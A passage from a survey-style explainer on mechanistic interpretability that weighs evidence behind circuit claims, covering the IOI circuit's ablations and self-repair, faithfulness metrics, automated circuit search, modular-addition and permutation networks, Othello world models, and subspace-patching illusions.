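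This makes a harmless ablation much harder to interpret. It may mean that the component is irrelevant, or that the component produces the behaviour in the intact network and something else takes over when it is removed. The three name movers are an example of the second case. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classes the problem as overdetermination, in which several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour, and recommends more targeted interventions. Unlike *h*₁ and *h*₂ in the three-unit network, which are always active together, a backup head may contribute little until an experimenter removes the original. McGrath and colleagues add that important components may be the most likely to have such protection, in which case ranking components by ablation damage would miss them. A large drop after an ablation is still informative, since repair was usually incomplete.

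### Why two heads lower the right answer

The two negative name movers were puzzling because they work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which limits the penalty when those predictions are wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined the stronger one, head 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from zero), on ordinary web text.

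Given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model tend to predict "love" again because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score for predicting it again, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues called this copy suppression. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so the head suppresses it. On this account, the head is not specialized for names or indirect objects.

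The evidence covers the head's weights as well as its behaviour. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes the head lower that token's own score more than almost any other, placing it among the ten most suppressed. When the model is about to predict a token, the weights direct attention to that same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

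effect explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains) / (change when the head's direct effect is gone).

The result was 76.9%, averaged over web text. One part of the test favours the hypothesis, because the researchers used the model's intermediate predictions, rather than the head's weights, to decide which earlier tokens the head could still act on. They also did not explain how strongly the head acts in a given context. Still, the figure covers the kind of text the model was trained on, not 15 sentence templates, so the claim is much broader than the original label.

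Copy suppression also accounts for part of the self-repair. With the name movers disabled, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less. This explained 39% of the self-repair on IOI. The backup heads compensate differently, by attending more to a name when the name movers are not copying it.

The term "copy suppression" replaces the label "negative name mover" but doesn't rule out the idea that these heads hedge. Head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident. Such heads might form because they reduce overconfidence, but McDougall and colleagues left that question open.

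### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% faithfulness score depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit the same and varied the ablation method. Wang and colleagues described a circuit of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, which best matches the original hypothesis. The median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone produces a stronger preference for "Mary" than the full model does. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with those from a single other prompt rather than with averages, and when they ablated at every token position rather than only the specified ones. Some combinations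 of these choices gave scores below 0%.

Even the order of the arithmetic mattered. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the ratio:

mean LD of circuit / mean LD of model.

Another method is to take the ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The first method gives 5/5, or 100%. The second gives the average of 75% and 200%, or 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts.

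The variation in scores between prompts is a more serious problem for the explanation. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. These scores are ratios that can become very large when the model's own logit difference is close to zero, so the most extreme values are not very informative. But the middle half of the scores also spanned up to 50 percentage points, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

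Miller and colleagues did not conclude that one ablation is correct. The choice of ablation helps define the task. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that passes this test must include the components that supply it. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to distinguish between the names. This agrees with Joshi and colleagues, who hold that ablating a circuit measures an effect of that particular ablation and does not yet establish a unique location.

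### Hypothesis tests for six circuits

A score also needs a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a small Transformer, so the correct circuit is known. The other four were the IOI circuit, an induction circuit, a circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and one that predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The strict tests were as follows:

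- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher on about half the inputs. The tolerance was |*P*(circuit scores higher) − ½| < 0.1.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relation to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

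| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | IOI | Later year | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The IOI circuit failed all three tests. About 20% of its connections could be removed with little effect on how well it matched the model. This doesn't contradict the minimality result of Wang and colleagues, because they tested heads rather than connections, and they accepted a head if it mattered once some suitably chosen set of other heads had been removed.

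The strict tests are hard to pass. A circuit that scored below the model on every input would fail the equivalence test, however small the difference. Passing a test means only that it found no clear violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the first two tests would miss a real one. The induction and Python circuits, the only ones from trained networks to pass any of these tests, came from small Transformers, where a circuit can be wrong in fewer ways.

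Shi and colleagues therefore added more flexible tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the model's size. Removing it also did more damage than removing a random circuit of equal size, whether that circuit was drawn from the whole model or only from the parts outside the IOI circuit. So the IOI circuit is far from arbitrary, but it can't fully substitute for the model and it contains unnecessary parts.

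When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from similar prompts, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the IOI circuit alone. They concluded that the damage caused by removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

### Automatic search

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching. It starts at the output and moves back towards the input. At each connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt and drops the connection if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. The paper reports that ACDC recovered most of the components in circuits that people had already found.

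That is a reasonable first check, but it treats the earlier circuits as correct. Miller and colleagues showed that this can mislead, even with compiled networks. The reference circuits included a connection that carries information about token positions. This information is the same for every input, so a search that works by swapping activations between inputs can't detect that the connection matters. ACDC and two other algorithms seemed to make mistakes, but all three recovered the correct circuit perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined it using the same kind of ablation and had the algorithms search over connections. McGrath and colleagues pointed out that self-repair also makes automatic search harder, because each ablation changes what later components do.

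ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every connection, so researchers turned to faster approximations. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an activation from its gradient:

estimated effect ≈ (replacement activation − original activation) × gradient of the score.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked how much the circuits from such methods vary. When they computed the effects exactly in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With the approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

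They then drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts, repeated the search on each, and compared the circuits by their Jaccard index:

*J* = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit.

Across three models and three tasks, including IOI, the average similarity between circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72% of their connections. New datasets and reworded prompts gave more similar circuits, at 0.790 and 0.799. Changing the search settings could make the circuits differ more than either of these changes did. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven sets of options produced circuits of 3 to 12 connections, and some of these circuits shared almost no connections.

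Those seven circuits also disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. Poor circuits can be expected to differ from one another, and their variation is weak evidence about a circuit that people assembled over months of experiments. The variation in exact effects is more relevant to hand-made circuits, because it does not depend on a search algorithm. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may share a stable core of connections while the rest vary, which their index would not reveal because it counts all connections equally. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. Disagreement between circuits does not by itself show that several are equally good, a possibility that researchers have examined exhaustively in tiny networks. Later work, such as the benchmark MIB, compares search methods on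 shared tasks.

### Moving a head's role to another prompt

In the most recent re-test, Quirke checked the labels on individual heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the four tests from the clock-time example (ablation, probing, restoration and transfer to another prompt). The other tasks included arithmetic, comparisons and dates.

Heads that passed the first three tests often failed the fourth. In Mistral, restoring the leading head for date questions at the prompt positions reversed essentially all the damage from ablation, but moving its activation into a prompt that asked for the opposite calculation raised the log-probability of the transferred answer by only 0.001. Other heads shifted the answer more, but the controls shifted it about as much, as with the clock times.

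A failed transfer is informative only if the method could have detected a successful one. Quirke checked this with a function vector, which raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, the same vector had no effect. A similar intervention could override the instruction in a small Transformer trained on addition and subtraction, but in only one of three training runs. The heads in the larger models might therefore carry something the method could not move, and Quirke does not claim that transferable states are absent.

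Quirke did not test GPT-2's IOI heads, but the experiment on the S-inhibition heads comes close to a transfer test. Moving these heads' outputs between prompts reversed the model's choice of name, while outputs with a random name and the original position only weakened it. This supports the claim that the heads carry information about which name to avoid. It does not show that they would do so outside the templates. Nor does it show that they select the procedure, since every prompt required the same one.

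## Small networks whose algorithm can be worked out in full

The IOI circuit is hard to verify because nobody knows GPT-2's algorithm in advance and no experimenter can try every prompt. A small network trained on a mathematical task is easier to verify because researchers understand the task completely and can run the network on every possible input. If they still disagree about how such a network works, the size of language models is not the only source of uncertainty.

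### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, the count restarts from zero at a fixed number, called the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add with a modulus of 113. The network quickly memorised its training data, which was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, but it learned to add the remaining pairs only after about 10,000 passes through that data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

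Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is the frequency. It represents the angle by its cosine and sine and adds two angles using the identities

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

Each candidate answer *c* then gets the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the right answer.

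On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, for example, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and the second gives −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, the position of 1. The answer 1 scores cos 0° = 1, its neighbour 2 scores 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998, only slightly less than the right answer. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 away from the right answer, but at frequency 35 those same answers score −0.99.

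Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence:

1. The network's weights and activations are periodic. The vectors for the input numbers contain substantial waves at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of them.
2. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the activations closely follow the sines and cosines of *w*(*a* + *b*).
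3. Of the 512 neurons, 433 have more than 85% of their variance explained by products and sums of waves at a single frequency.
4. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores does substantial damage, while removing all the others lowers the loss by 70%.

This is much stronger evidence than researchers had for the IOI circuit. It covers every input and includes the weights, and the ablations have large effects in the predicted direction. The formula for the scores explains 95% of their variance, and replacing the real scores with the formula's improves the network's performance. The remaining 5% therefore does not help the network, but leaving it out makes the formula a simplified version of the actual computation.

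Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to clarify how the network learned. At each stage of training, they measured the loss using only the five frequencies. This loss began to fall well before the network could add pairs it had not been trained on. Its accuracy on those pairs jumped later, as it lost what it had memorised.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks with a modulus of 59. They named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock and pointed out that it must multiply a number that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. Attention can do this because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues therefore also trained networks with constant attention, which can only add the vectors for *a* and *b* before passing them to the neurons.

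These networks learned the task too. Zhong and colleagues found that they used a different algorithm, the Pizza, which takes the point halfway between *a* and *b* on the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, this midpoint lies on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which slice of the circle contains it. Neurons can do this by computing absolute values. The two algorithms give the answer *c* these scores:

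Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 6 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.97 for 7 + 6 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are nearly opposite on the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. For 10 + 4, the midpoint is exactly at the centre and every answer scores 0. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

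Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas on a constant-attention network by isolating one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who knew only the Clock formula could have taken 75% as partial confirmation, although most of that fit comes from what the two formulas share.

As Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced constant attention with ordinary attention, their measurements shifted from matching the Pizza algorithm to matching the Clock, and some networks seemed to combine the two. Many networks fitted neither. Both algorithms require a network to represent numbers as points on circles, but only 34% of the one-layer Transformers that learned the task met a strict test for this. Among networks with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% did.

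### Attempts to unify the two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency similarly narrows the answer to numbers that are close together on its circle, and a few frequencies together leave only one candidate. The match is approximate because a prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by.

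McCracken and colleagues tested this across many networks and moduli, and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. But a description that covers both algorithms does not show which one a particular network uses.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' networks and examined all the neurons with the same frequency together. In both the supposed Pizza and the supposed Clock, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, which formed a filled disc. Adding two points on a circle produces such a disc, whereas the Clock would produce only the circle's edge. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same similarity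 between networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention.

This is good evidence that attention does not complete the multiplication before the neurons receive their inputs. Most of Nanda and colleagues' findings still stand, because both algorithms predict the waves they found in the weights and in the scores. The doubt is about the step in between. Zhong and colleagues could still tell the two kinds of network apart by measuring the scores, so the networks do differ, though it may be only in degree.

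The choice of mathematical tool can also hide an algorithm. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to need every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one networks use for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a Fourier transform designed for addition. Writing each number as a power of a suitable base turns multiplication into addition of exponents. With a modulus of 7, for instance, 6 = 3³ and 4 = 3⁴, so their product is 3⁷, which equals 3. A transform suited to these exponents shows a few clean frequencies in the network's input vectors.

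### Networks that multiply permutations

A permutation of five items is a way of reordering them. There are 120, and carrying out one after another gives a third, called their product. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to compute this product and proposed that they do so with matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix *ρ*(*a*) to every permutation *a* so that multiplying matrices matches multiplying permutations:

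*ρ*(*a*)*ρ*(*b*) = *ρ*(*ab*).

The network then scores each candidate *c* by the trace of *ρ*(*abc*⁻¹), the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when *c* = *ab*. If the matrices are rotations, this is the Clock algorithm.

Chughtai and colleagues supported the proposal with much the same kinds of evidence as Nanda and colleagues had used. In their main network, two sets of matrices, one of single numbers (1 or −1) and one of 4 × 4 matrices, accounted for nearly all the variation in the input weights and 84.8% of the variance in the scores. When they removed the part of the neurons' activations that corresponds to the 4 × 4 matrix of the product, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from random guessing.

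Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it does not multiply matrices. They noticed that the input to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values. Suppose the first permutation moves the item in position 5 to position *i*, and the second moves the item in position *j* to position 1. The product then moves the item in position 5 to position 1 exactly when *i* = *j*. One of the neurons they describe tests this by computing

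activation = max(0, 2(*i* − *j*)).

The first neuron outputs zero when *i* = *j*, but also when *i* is smaller than *j*, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to distinguish the two cases. Both neurons output zero only when *i* = *j*, which means that the product belongs to the set of permutations, called a coset, that move the item in position 5 to position 1. Testing all 25 pairs of positions identifies the product.

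### Why the evidence fitted both accounts

The two accounts are hard to separate because the 4 × 4 matrices describe where each item goes. Any number that depends only on where a permutation sends one item equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries in its 4 × 4 matrix. Weights that encode cosets therefore pass a test for weights that encode matrices. The ablation cannot separate the accounts either, because removing everything that depends on the product's matrix also removes its coset information.

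Chughtai and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in the neurons' activations came from the matrices for the two inputs and for their product. The table compares their results for the 4 × 4 matrices with a direct calculation for the single coset neuron above, assuming all pairs of permutations are equally common.

| Source of variance | Measured by Chughtai and colleagues | Calculated for the coset neuron |
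|---|---|---|
| Matrix of one input | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| Matrix of the other input | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| Matrix of the product | 11.3% | 11.8% |
| Remainder | 12.1% | 10.6% |

The match is close, although the coset neuron never multiplies two matrices. Chughtai and colleagues had suggested that the remainder was a by-product of multiplying matrices with a simple non-linear step, but subtracting one position from another produces the same numbers. The small number of distinct values distinguishes the two accounts, and explained variance does not detect it.

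A third account combines the first two. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the network learns a finite set of vectors that the matrices rearrange. For the 4 × 4 matrices, one such set consists of five evenly spaced vectors, which the matrices rearrange as the permutations rearrange five items. Each neuron compares the positions of two of these vectors along a fixed line. This explains why Chughtai and colleagues found matrices and Stander and colleagues found cosets. According to Wu and colleagues, both groups had overlooked the set of vectors.

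*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) still builds on the matrix account, using it to explain networks that learn multiplication tables in which some elements have no inverse. McCracken and colleagues instead conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group, a class of mathematical structures that includes modular addition and permutations.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

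Wu and colleagues wanted to compare these explanations without relying on a researcher's judgement. They used a standard from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which requires an explanation to help prove that the network is accurate. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy, as a percentage. This bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong.

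One valid verifier ignores the explanation and always returns 0%. Another also ignores it but runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy at the greatest cost. A good explanation should make it possible to get close to the exact figure with much less computation. Wu and colleagues' verifier does this in three steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
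2. It calculates how far the right answer leads every wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.

If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network, and no score in the real network differs from its idealised value by more than 2, the right answer still wins by at least 1 point. The explanation saves the verifier work because the idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically. The right answer's lead is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs of permutations and does not have to be calculated separately for each one.

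Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies for proving lower bounds on the accuracy of small Transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. They used the length of a proof, which is proportional to the time needed to verify it, to measure how much the explanation behind it simplifies the network. They used the gap between the guaranteed accuracy and the true accuracy to measure how faithful the explanation is. Both measures are needed because checking every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding, while a guarantee of 0% accuracy is quick to verify but useless. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

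For networks that multiply permutations of five items, Wu and colleagues' verifier ran three times as fast as checking every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not obtain any useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. This supports their account, although the earlier explanations may still allow a proof that they did not find. For the other 55% of networks, a weak bound could mean that the explanation is wrong or that the verifier's estimates are too cautious.

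A factor of three is a modest saving for such a small network, and the problem is harder for larger ones. Gross and colleagues identify the main obstacle as the small, unstructured errors by which real weights differ from the idealised pattern. A short proof has to allow for the worst case. If 100 errors of up to 0.01 all point the same way, they add up to as much as 1, whereas errors with random signs would typically add up to about 0.1 at most. These pessimistic estimates compound from one step to the next until the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Checking every input is infeasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts.

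*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives a different kind of proof, which derives what an idealised, extremely wide network will learn from training on a class of tasks that includes addition with an odd modulus. That network's neurons spread evenly over all the frequencies, and their individual errors cancel out in a kind of majority vote. Nanda and colleagues' network used only five of 56 frequencies, so the theorem does not describe it directly.

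### Listing every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the usual tests would single out one explanation even if carried out perfectly. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They used two common strategies, one that finds a circuit and then interprets it, and another that starts with an algorithm and looks for a matching part of the network.

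Neither strategy led to a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. Several algorithms passed the causal tests for matching the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that such exhaustive searches also find many incompatible explanations in networks with random weights. Partly on this basis, it argues more broadly that the usual evidence is not enough to determine a single explanation.

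Even the original three-unit network, with a threshold of 1, has many candidates. Of its eight possible sets of hidden units, including the empty set, six reproduce the output on every input when the remaining units are set to zero. These are the sets that contain *h*₁ or *h*₂, since either unit is enough.

Some differences between explanations are harmless. If a unit is active whenever *a* or *b* is true, one researcher may say that it computes "*a* or *b*", while another treats activity as "false" and says that it computes "neither *a* nor *b*", but they agree about everything the unit does. The difference is more serious when two explanations identify circuits with different components, because they imply that someone would have to change different parts of the network to alter its behaviour.

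## Interventions on learned directions and subspaces

Researchers cannot list every candidate explanation for a larger network, but they can choose a task where they know what the network should keep track of. Board games work well because a program can compute the position after any sequence of moves. The best-known example is Othello, a two-player game with black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a disc can change colour many times during a game.

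### A board inside the network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer Transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network saw only lists of moves, such as "A4", and was never given the rules or a board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation alone does not explain this, since a network trained without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

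Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each tile was empty, black or white. The table shows the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Probe | Network with random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The probe with a hidden layer did little better than the linear probe on the random network, so its success on the trained network depended on what that network had learned.

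To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed one tile and adjusted the activations *x* until the probe reported the new board:

*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂loss(probe(*x*), new board)/∂*x*,

where *α* sets the size of each adjustment. They did this in every layer from the fourth onwards, since later layers would otherwise bring back information about the old board. If the edited board had *N* legal moves, they compared these with the network's top *N* predictions and counted both illegal predictions and missed moves. Over 1,000 edits, the network made 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it made 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

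This is much better evidence than probe accuracy, because each edit had to produce a particular set of moves the researchers could calculate in advance.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Since linear probes had failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a linear representation in the same network by changing the labels (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). Linear probes that classified tiles as black, white or empty were at most 75.0% accurate, while those that classified them as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, reached 99.6%. Always guessing a tile's most common state at that point in the game was 61.8% accurate.

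These ownership labels suit the task because the same rule applies to both players. The earlier linear probes failed because they looked for colour. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a probe for colour has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong variable.

Editing the model's representation of the board also became simpler. Adding the direction for "mine" to the activations changed a disc's owner and left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc and left 0.02 errors.

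Nanda and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that the network always computes the board first and then the legal moves. If it did, the complete board should be readable in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves were often readable first, increasingly so towards the end. Most of the few empty tiles left late in the game are legal moves, so the network may use a simpler rule there. Yet editing the board representation still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggested that several mechanisms operate side by side. The edits show that the board representation can control the predicted moves, but not that every prediction depends on it.

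In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. The models learned similar board features, and a method that needs no labels matched these features to the board with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network, but doesn't show how the models use these features.

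### Matching a network to an algorithm

An Othello edit changes the network's representation of one part of the board. Causal abstraction is a more general way to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, including its intermediate steps. The researcher changes a step in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the two give the same answer.

Suppose a model correctly computes 2 × (3 + 5) = 16, and a researcher thinks it adds the numbers in brackets before multiplying, with some vector in the model holding the inner sum, 8. The researcher runs the model on another problem, 3 × (2 + 1), whose inner sum is 3, and patches the vector from that run into the original run. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now compute 2 × 3 and answer 6.

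If the model instead answers 9, the vector may hold the final result of the second problem. If it still answers 16, the model may not use the vector, or another component may compensate. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

A variable may not have neurons of its own, however. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions to patch. It replaces the activation *b* with

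*b*′ = *b* + *R*ᵀ(*Rs* − *Rb*).

Here *b* contains the *n* activations at the chosen place when the network processes the base input (the problem whose answer should change), and *s* contains the activations at the same place for the source input. *R* is a matrix with *d* rows and *n* columns. Its rows are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace the researcher wants to patch. *Rs* and *Rb* are the coordinates of *s* and *b* in that subspace, and the transpose *R*ᵀ converts the difference between them into a change in the *n* activations. The network then continues its computation from *b*′.

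For example, with two neurons and *R* = (1, 1)/√2, the patch sets the sum of the two activations to its source value and leaves their difference at its base value.

DAS holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts *R* by gradient descent until the patched network gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. In the first experiments, it found perfect matches for an equality relation and for entailment between words. But the entailment representation consisted of separate representations of the two words, so the perfect score did not show that the network represented the relation itself.

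*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns how many dimensions the subspace needs. The paper applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on a simple reasoning task, and reached about 85% accuracy even on unfamiliar kinds of examples.

### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Because DAS searches for directions that produce the predicted answers, getting those answers is weaker evidence that the network normally uses the directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how the search can give misleading results.

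Suppose a component has two activations, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The first is +1 or −1 and tracks the variable of interest, but the rest of the network does not use it. The output depends on *h*₂, which is 0 for every input. The component therefore contributes nothing to the network's use of the variable. The table shows the results of patching from the source (1, 0) into the base (−1, 0).

| What the researcher patches | Activations after patching | Output |
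|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | (1, 0) | 0 |
| *h*₂ | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The last patch takes the sum of the activations (1) from the source and keeps their difference (−1) from the base. Only the activations (0, 1) have that sum and difference, and no input produces them. The patch uses the variation in *h*₁ to change *h*₂, so the output responds to the variable. Makelov and colleagues call *h*₁ disconnected and *h*₂ dormant, and they consider it an illusion that the network stores the variable in their combined direction.

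In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward layer computes 3,072 activations and then compresses them into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal that encodes which name comes first in the indirect-object task. They searched the feed-forward part of layer 8, which the original circuit study had not found important. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output.

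The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name. The last column shows how often the patch made the model predict the wrong name.

| Place | What the researchers patched | Preference removed | Prediction flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, layer 8 | All activations | −8% | 0.0% |
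| | Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| | The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | All activations | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| | Learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| | The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The feed-forward direction behaves like the two-unit example. Patching it has a considerable effect, but patching the whole layer does not, and removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. The second check is less clear-cut there, because no part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, and Makelov and colleagues counted as disconnected only what three name-mover heads do not read.

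In a control experiment that replaced the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones, there was still a direction with an even stronger effect than the original. Such directions can therefore exist whether or not the layer has learned anything about the task.

The same mechanism helps explain why edits to stored facts succeed in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that between layers 20 and 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention almost completely stopped working. So an edit can create a new pathway to the answer in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

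### The reply

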